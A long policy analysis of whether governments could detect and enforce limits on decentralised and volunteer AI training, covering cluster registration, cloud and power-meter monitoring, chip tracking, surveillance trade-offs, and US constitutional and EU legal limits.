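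Companies usually spread training across several sites to get enough electricity, not to hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes the head of the largest American utility as saying that some sites could readily supply one gigawatt, but that five gigawatts would "take some work". The smaller sites a company might build instead would still be enormous, so a regulator would have little trouble finding them.

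Kryś and colleagues describe four ways in which distributed training could weaken compute governance. The first is splitting a run into parts small enough to avoid reporting, as in Ball's example of a run split among four data centres. They call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. Splitting a run does not make it legal if the limit applies to the total compute behind a model, but cloud providers may have to share information to detect the split. Volunteers don't need to divide anything, because each of their machines is already far below any reporting limit.

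The second is that more groups become able to train advanced models. Kryś and colleagues thought this could matter especially if the companies that publish open weights stopped doing so. That is close to the prediction that a ban would push people towards joint training, but they did not predict that such training would be secret. They also stressed that the new methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing the amount they need, and that the largest companies can adopt the same methods.

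The other two effects are weaker detection and the loss of a single off-switch. Today, running a powerful open model for many users requires data-centre chips, and the authorities can cut off access to those. A network like the one Alexander Long proposed, which would run the model on its members' machines, would have no single point where the authorities could cut it off. Some developers want this result. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) lists the same four properties of chips that Sastry and colleagues identified and says that a decentralised training protocol "attacks this bottleneck directly".

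### Registering clusters

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². No decentralised run has yet reached the 10²⁴ threshold, but Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would both have needed approval. The treaty would enforce these limits by requiring owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility.

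The proposal includes estimates of how well a government could find clusters of different sizes within its own borders. These are the researchers' judgements, not the results of a trial.

| Means of detection | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use | No use | No use |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful | No use | No use | No use | No use |
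| Compulsory registration | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | No use |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | No use |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use |
| Interviews and informants | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | No use |
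| Time until registered | 1 day | 10 days | 100 days | 2 years | Never |

Dividing a company's chips among smaller buildings would defeat satellite surveillance, the best-known means of detection, but leave several others. Paper records and information from people would still be useful for detecting much smaller sites.

The registration threshold of 16 H100s is meant to exempt hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, match about 160 good gaming cards. Registration would still catch some contributors to decentralised runs, though not a person with a gaming card. Each Covenant-72B node had at least eight B200s, which together are slightly faster than 16 H100s, so its owner would have had to register it.

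Better training methods would gradually make this threshold too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, then within about 4.6 years a regulator who wanted to keep the same models out of reach would have to lower the threshold from 160 gaming cards to a single card (3^4.6 ≈ 160). The proposed treaty would also restrict AI research to try to prevent this. Its designers doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

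### Cloud records and power meters

Someone who rents chips leaves records with the chips' owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible measures by how soon governments could use them. Cloud providers already record chip type, hours of use, power draw and network traffic, mostly for billing. Governments could also require them to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and to warn the authorities when a customer's chip-hours approach a legal limit. Providers could do this without reading the customer's code or data.

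Software can also use these records to estimate whether a customer is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time, but nobody had systematically tested them on customers who were trying to fool them. Even without deception, if 10 out of 1,000 customers were training models and the software misjudged 5 per cent of each group, it would flag nine or ten of those 10 along with about 50 innocent customers. A regulator could reasonably question a customer because of a flag, but would need more evidence to prosecute.

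These checks would expose a company that rented most of its chips, unless it used several providers that did not share information. A company with its own data centres has no provider to report it. Cloud checks would miss a volunteer's home gaming computer, but they would reach some volunteers, because many of the machines in Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were servers and some contributors rented them.

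Power meters could help at sites the regulator already knows about. During ordinary training, a cluster repeats the same kind of step, so its power use has a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a whole-facility meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator claimed only to be running finished models and did not disguise the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

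Of eight ways tested for an operator to hide the rhythm, only one worked. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small-scale training, an operator using this method also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model.

This partly fills a gap that Ansari noted in April, when no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, but it is still a simulation of one monitored cluster. The method might also work at each site of a company's distributed run, because the chips there repeat training steps between exchanges with the other sites. It would not help find a site the company had not declared, and it was not designed for homes.

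### Tracking chips and money

A chip registry would identify every advanced chip and record its owner. A company that bought thousands of chips would then have to account for them wherever it put them. Regulators could check the record by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back.

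Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. These measurements can show that a chip has left the country, but they can't identify the building it is in or what it is calculating. Chips that count their own operations could do more, but developing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of them into use would take another four years.

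A registry's main weakness is the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Sales records from manufacturers and dealers would help fill in the rest of the registry, but if the first buyer resold the chips secretly, the records would not show who has them now. A registry of advanced chips would also be almost no use for finding volunteers, since it would not cover ordinary gaming cards.

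A regulator could also trace a company through its finances. At 2025 prices, 2,000 H100s would cost more than $60 million, which is difficult to spend without involving banks, suppliers and accountants. Kryś and colleagues estimated that six start-ups organising decentralised training had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, so a regulator could begin by asking their investors.

Contributors are harder to trace through money. A network that pays them in cryptocurrency normally leaves a public record of payments, but the record shows account numbers, not names. If a contributor sells the coins through an exchange, the exchange may know their name. Unpaid volunteers leave no payment record.

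### Whistleblowers and inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check that a developer is following the rules. Governments could use the three oldest methods soonest. These are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The other three need more research before they could withstand a determined cheat. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips, which either intercept the data passing between chips or measure things like power use.

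Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts to design a system, but they did not test it. They acknowledge that a whistleblower programme's success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they feel, and that questioning those accomplices depends on how well they can lie.

Their analysis deals with a single organisation running thousands of advanced chips for months, even in many places. It therefore covers the company with many sites but not the volunteer network. They warn that checking smaller amounts of computing could mean intruding on consumer hardware.

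Spreading a run across more buildings may make whistleblowers more useful, because it generally takes more people to install and repair the machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a modelling study, concluded that well-funded developers could pass current thresholds on dispersed hardware at extra cost. It also concluded that chip registries and whistleblowers are among the stronger responses.

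Inspectors can confirm what the other methods suggest. Ansari considers inspections usable now, though they take too much labour to provide constant monitoring. An inspector inside a data centre will recognise it as one, but may not be able to tell that it is part of a larger run. If a company is responsible, its contracts, payroll and internal messages probably contain the rest of the evidence. An inspector who found one volunteer's computer would learn which software it ran and which machines it contacted, but might never learn who owned the others.

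### Can a volunteer network be both large and secret?

A volunteer network has to advertise to strangers. It needs to publish software they can install, give their machines an address to contact, and send fixes when something breaks. When training ends, it has to share the model or provide some way to use it. An investigator can join by following the same instructions as any other recruit.

Pluralis-8B attracted join requests from 612 internet addresses, and its organisers could see all of them. Investigators who joined a similar network might see some of the other members' addresses and use them to estimate its size. Suppose they recorded 100 addresses one week and 100 the next, and 20 were on both lists. If every member was equally likely to appear each time, the network would have about:

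100 × 100 ÷ 20 = 500 members

The true number could be quite different. Some people stay connected all day while others appear once a month, one person can have several addresses, and an address can point to the wrong country, as Chinese Bitcoin miners' addresses did after the 2021 ban. The regulator would know that the network existed and roughly how large it was long before it could identify the members.

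A network could admit only friends. Fifty people who each lent a gaming card for eight hours a day would supply about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in six months. That is one-sixtieth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and less than the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval for. Such a group might well stay secret, but it would be better off fine-tuning a model it already had.

However, a small group could train a larger model if each member owned many data-centre chips. It would have fewer people who might reveal the run, but its chip purchases would be easier to notice and its clusters might need to be registered.

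A run can also be easy to find but hard to stop. Organisers could advertise openly from a country where the run was legal, while members elsewhere took part illegally. File-sharing networks have worked like this for years. A regulator could easily find the project's website but would have to identify local members one at a time, which raises the same legal questions as any search of private computers.

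The available cases may exaggerate how visible these networks are. The organisers of all the large decentralised runs so far have publicised them because they wanted contributors, investors or attention, and few outsiders would have heard of a successful secret run. Still, Covenant-72B's organisers struggled to fill 20 places even with public advertising and payment, so a secret project would probably find it hard to gather many times that number.

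### Would closing the coordinator end the run?

For most current systems, shutting down the coordinator would at least interrupt the run. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two jobs a coordinator may do: technical coordination, where every machine sends its updates through the same server, and organisational coordination, where a company or team assigns work, watches for failures and decides who may join. The first ends if the server is shut down, and the second if the company or team is stopped.

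In a fully peer-to-peer network, machines would exchange updates directly, check one another's work and admit newcomers without anyone's approval. If some machines disappeared, the rest would reorganise and continue, and replacements could get what they needed from the remaining machines. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training system had fully achieved this, although some developers were aiming for it.

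The Pluralis-8B training run continued despite hundreds of departures, but the authorities could have stopped it by seizing the company's own machines. The volunteers could not have continued without rebuilding the parts of the model that those machines held.

Whether anyone could restart a run depends on who has the weights. In a DiLoCo run, any member could save the latest full model and invite the others to a new address. If the network instead splits the model among its members, there might be no full copy, and losing the coordinator could mean losing the model.

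The people may be harder to replace than the server. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the participants who restarted its projects had the public code, but they produced a much smaller model than they had announced. Somebody still had to choose the data, repair faults and persuade contributors to return. If the authorities closed a run early, contributors would lose little by giving up, but they would have a much stronger reason to restart if the model was nearly finished.

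## How much surveillance would enforcement need, and what would limit it?

A government could enforce a release ban, or a cap on large training runs, by watching companies, cloud providers and the owners of specialised chips. It would have to watch homes only to stop small groups from training on gaming cards, and those groups cannot yet train anything that would justify such monitoring. In the United States, the constitutional protection of the home would be a serious obstacle to monitoring of this kind, though free-speech law is a bigger problem for the release ban itself.

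### Four levels of enforcement

| Level | Subjects | Information collected | Effect on hobbyists | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duties on companies | Developers and download sites | Published models, test results, uploaders' accounts | Makes models harder to find and volunteers harder to recruit | Testing costs and fewer models to choose from |
| 2. Cloud reporting | Customers who rent chips | Identity, payments, hours of use | Exposes volunteers who rent machines | Loss of anonymity for customers |
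| 3. Chip registration | Owners of data-centre chips | Owner, location, resale | Exposes volunteers who own servers | Paperwork, and possible misuse of remote controls |
| 4. Home monitoring | Owners of gaming cards and home internet users | Network traffic, or what each card calculates | Could reach almost everyone | Privacy of millions of households |

Regulators could enforce most of a release ban through duties on companies alone, because the ban applies to people who publish models. They would need to know what developers release and what download sites host. This information would not reveal private training runs, but volunteers usually recruit members and share the finished model on public websites, and enforcement would make both harder.

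Small developers would bear most of the cost of compulsory testing, as Techdirt, a technology-policy site, argued in July 2026. A $1 million test would hardly matter to a frontier laboratory, but it would cost ten times as much as the computing for Pluralis-8B, which would have been about $100,000 at the rental price Cruz gives. Exempting weak models, as Amodei proposes, would remove most of this burden if developers could show cheaply that their models were weak.

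Cloud reporting becomes more intrusive as the threshold falls. Suppose providers had to report any customer who used 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $330,000 to rent. Few customers spend that much on one project. But each place in the Covenant-72B run supplied less than that, about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, worth $94,000, and each outside place in Pluralis-8B supplied about 1.7 × 10²⁰, worth about $560. To find renters that small, providers would have to report students, small firms and anyone else who had spent a few hundred dollars on computing.

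Chip registration follows the principle in the title of Christiano (2018), *Surveil things, not people*. A threshold like the one in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would not cover gaming cards. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a personal blog post, calls a related proposal for chip tracking and hardware kill-switches "unsettlingly authoritarian". This objection is much stronger against kill-switches than against a list of owners, because whoever controls the switches can shut down a rival's or a critic's computers.

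To detect training in homes, internet providers could look for typical traffic, or card makers could install software that reports what each card calculates. Traffic would be a poor guide. A volunteer training a model with 1.5 billion weights would upload about 750 megabytes every few hundred steps, which would look much like a cloud backup if encrypted. With a model split by Pluralis's method, a gaming card running at a fifth of its full speed might upload about 5.5 Mbps, similar to a live video stream. A government that insisted on finding these people would therefore need software on their computers, and at this fourth level Howard's warning about policing personal computers becomes true.

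### Would a government need to watch homes?

Pooled home computers are currently too weak to train a model dangerous enough to justify watching homes, assuming such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If a ban attracted ten times as many outside machines as Pluralis-8B had, they could supply about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in half a year, which is too little by a factor of about 170. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, the gap would close in a little under five years (3^4.7 ≈ 170).

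The 10²⁶ figure is a guess. If 10²⁵ were enough, the gap would close in about two and a half years. But better methods would help others too, so by then many companies and foreign laboratories could presumably build the same model, and home volunteers would be a small part of the problem.

Fine-tuning is a more immediate problem than pooled training. One person can fine-tune a downloaded model on a single gaming card without sending any data, so internet traffic would not reveal it. A government that considered fine-tuned models dangerous enough would have a reason to monitor home computers today, even if nobody ever trained a model jointly. The warning about surveillance is usually made about pooled training, but it is more convincing for fine-tuning.

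### The case for intrusive monitoring

The strongest reason to monitor homes is the possibility that one hidden model could kill a huge number of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he is writing about technology as a whole, not AI training. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

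Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the consequences for themselves. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss at least 80. States would have to be able to catch almost everyone who began preparing an attack, which would mean watching everyone.

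To show what mass surveillance might involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. It uploads video and sound, software looks for suspicious activity, and human officers check what the software finds. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output.

If a home-trained model could be a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, monitoring software on graphics cards would seem a mild precaution. Bostrom also says that whether monitoring is feasible depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether the authorities can distinguish them from activities that should remain legal. Joint training takes months, which gives investigators time, but on a home computer it is hard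 to see and hard to tell apart from gaming or video work.

Large training runs also need clusters of data-centre chips, which are scarcer than the glass and batteries in Bostrom's imaginary bomb. He considers restricting materials a great way to deal with some threats, and useless only when the ingredients are already too common. As long as dangerous models need scarce chips, his reasoning supports controlling the chips first. He similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need their own machine. The closest equivalent in AI is a closed model that people use through a company.

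*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The objection is weak against Bostrom's imaginary bomb, since he already assumes that such people are extremely rare, but it is stronger when applied to joint training. If one person in a million wanted a catastrophe, there would be about 340 such people in the United States, and they would have to find one another or recruit hundreds of volunteers who did not know what the model was for. A lone attacker would do better to modify an existing model.

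Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what it would take to protect civilisation against any black ball.

### The case against it

Opponents fear how a government could use such a system. Bostrom himself mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Software that can recognise forbidden training must also inspect permitted work, including a journalist's or a dissident's. If it can also switch a card off, anyone who breaks into the system could disable millions of computers at once.

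Howard argues that licensing and surveillance would concentrate power, and that society needs to be able to defend itself as well as be defended. The industry's open letter of July 2026 warns that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. If a government banned open models and monitored home computers, people would depend on a handful of companies and have little privacy in which to build an alternative.

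Governments have overreacted to real threats before. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) notes that there were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. The essay argues that, in hindsight, the trade-off was not worth it. It recommends investing in safeguards while demanding evidence about the risks and how well the safeguards work.

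The case for monitoring depends on how much of the risk it would remove, so the size of the worst disaster can't settle the argument for either side. Suppose hidden models created a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, which is Bostrom's minimum for the devastation of civilisation. That would be about 1.2 million expected deaths a year. If 99 per cent of the risk came from stolen, foreign or fine-tuned models, stopping all joint home training would prevent at most 12,000 of them. This would still be a very large benefit, so the conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody knows. For now, there is good reason to think that home-trained models account for a tiny share of the risk, because they are weak.

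Scott Alexander offers a reason to wait. In Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that the public would resist preparing for AI-assisted crime but that governments would ban open weights soon after the first serious incident. He makes an important exception for biological attacks, because AI might go from slightly improving them to transforming them before anyone attempted a small one. Bostrom also expects spectacular warnings to create support for extreme measures. If both are right, governments are most likely to adopt home monitoring in a panic, without careful limits.

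### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

American courts have not decided whether publishing weights is speech. The closest cases concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for his paper and his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations.

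The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the decision has no legal force. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), from a different appeals court, is a stronger precedent. It held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code, which engineers discuss with one another. Nobody can read billions of weights and understand what they mean, and people publish them mainly so that machines can use them. He borrows an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the lock speech.

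Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion and compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code, but Rozenshtein more accurately describes the opinion as leaving that question open.

He also allows that a ban might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its object code. Rozenshtein replies that most people use closed models and do not need the weights. That answer is less convincing for someone who needs a model offline or wants one that a company refuses to provide. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) argues that what an AI model writes is speech and not conduct, which would strengthen the users' claim.

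The Supreme Court may soon have a chance to clarify how the First Amendment applies to code. In June 2026, Defense Distributed (2026), which publishes files for making guns, asked for more time to petition the Court over a New Jersey ban on distributing such files. One question in the case is whether each file of code must be shown to express something before the First Amendment protects it. A broad ruling could also affect model weights.

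Because the answer is uncertain, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous releases, list what courts usually require when a government makes people get permission before they speak:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a licence
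- a prompt decision
- a right to appeal to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A licensing law could meet these requirements by having officials publish a list of tested capabilities, decide within a fixed number of days, and present their evidence to a judge. A secret standard would be much harder to defend. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported in October that the Trump administration had not published its framework for licensing AI models and that it was unclear what the framework covered.

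An outright ban would face a harder test if weights are speech. To block publication in advance on national-security grounds, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government met this standard in 1979, when a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court order against one website that hosted weights could likewise become pointless if another site posted them.

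Mark and Scher think a law aimed at dangerous functions, regardless of any message, would face an easier test. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it accepted that the program's source code was speech. But they argue Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an agency could impose licences. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise sees only a narrow path for federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court decisions.

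Free-speech law would probably protect the tools for joint training better than the weights they produce. Programs that implement methods such as DiLoCo are source code, and researchers publish and discuss them much as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. A government could therefore win the right to ban certain weights but not the code for training new ones.

Duties on companies raise a smaller problem. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may also violate the First Amendment. They describe California's rules as an early test. If First Amendment challenges succeed, laws for even the lightest level of enforcement will need careful drafting.

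### What could investigators search?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and gives the home its strongest protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was a search requiring a warrant. Graphics cards also produce heat, so police could not lawfully scan houses for training computers this way without a warrant.

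Electricity records might be easier to get, but there are legal limits on collecting them. In a 2018 case about Naperville, Illinois, a federal appeals court held that collecting smart-meter readings every 15 minutes was a search because the readings reveal what people do at home. The court allowed the collection because the city used the data to run its grid and not to look for crimes. It suggested it might decide differently if police had easy access to the data.

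Records a company holds generally get less protection. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people have no Fourth Amendment claim over their bank records or the phone numbers they dial. It narrowed that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a week or more of mobile-phone location records. Appeals courts have usually let investigators collect, without a warrant, the internet addresses a person contacts, but long-term monitoring of every household would be much more likely to require one under *Carpenter*.

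This makes cloud reporting easier to defend than home monitoring, since banks already report large cash transactions under a law the Court upheld in 1974. But providers also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to object beforehand. A law that gave officials instant access to cloud providers' customer records could fail for the same reason.

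Requiring monitoring software on every gaming card would be the hardest measure to defend, because even an accurate program would produce too many false alarms. Suppose 20 million American homes had suitable cards, 600 of them were in a secret training run, and the software was right 99 per cent of the time. It would flag 594 of the homes that were taking part and about 200,000 that were not. Only about one flagged home in 340 would be taking part, which is far too few for a flag to justify a warrant.

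Ordinary police work would be more promising. An investigator could join the training run, note other members' IP addresses, ask internet providers who was using them, and then apply for warrants to search particular computers. This would find some members without examining anyone else's traffic.

### How the European Union treats open models

The European Union regulates open models without monitoring homes. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models when a provider places them on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, so a hobbyist who trains a model and keeps it private does not have to report it.

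Under the EU AI Act, a provider that releases a model with public weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply most of the technical documentation required for closed models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

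Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that amount of compute, and Marin's conventional run used only about a quarter. By the earlier estimates, home users would need between 64,000 and 390,000 gaming cards to reach the threshold in half a year. European volunteers therefore have little reason to hide a run from this law. If a joint run did reach the threshold, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the group's coordinator would usually be the responsible provider.

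The Act does not forbid publishing weights. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a risky model from the market, but an order cannot remove copies already downloaded. The European rules thus avoid most of the surveillance problem while giving regulators less control than a release ban is meant to. A future government that wanted to monitor homes would also face legal limits. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a directive that required telecom companies to keep records of everyone's communications.

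### Rules that need less monitoring

A government could restrict only models that show dangerous capabilities in tests. MacCarthy would make companies assess and reduce the risks of all their models, whether or not they publish the weights. If restrictions depended on test results, most hobbyists could train openly, since their models would be far too weak to show dangerous capabilities. The main people with a reason to hide would be those who wanted those capabilities, a much smaller group that investigators could more easily justify pursuing.

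This advantage could shrink as models improve. According to Alexander, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If nearly every useful new model failed the test, the rule would amount to a general ban on releasing frontier models, and ordinary users would have the same motive to train replacements as under any other ban. Testers could reduce this problem by asking how much a new model adds to what people can already download. They would also have to test the model after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can remove its safeguards.

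How export controls affect the motive for secret training depends on what they restrict. Chips and accounts on closed services are plausible examples of the chokepoints Khawam has in mind, since companies can refuse to supply them. Stout notes that, by the government's own account, the conduct that led it to threaten sanctions in July involved smuggled chips and fraudulent access to closed models, not open weights. Controls on chips or closed-service accounts would leave hobbyists free to download open models, giving them no new reason to train in secret.

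Controls on closed services can also backfire. An order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June gives people a reason to want their own weights. Requiring a licence to publish weights would backfire more, because it would cut off the open models they could turn to.

The proposal in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (October 2026) would most directly weaken the motive to train models underground. AI companies are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour so that they can cooperate against security threats without being accused of illegal collusion. The proposal would grant it only to laboratories that promised to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. According to the paper, American open releases are currently occasional and voluntary,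 so developers cannot plan around them and often choose Chinese models instead.

These releases could make joint training unattractive even if they were behind the frontier. Covenant-72B only matched an open model from 32 months earlier, so even a two-year-old American model would probably be better than anything volunteers could train. The proposal would let the largest laboratories cooperate more closely, which is a drawback for people who worry about concentrated power. It also would not satisfy anyone who wanted the capabilities that made a model fail its evaluation, but that person could fine-tune a released model at home much sooner than a secret network could train a new one.
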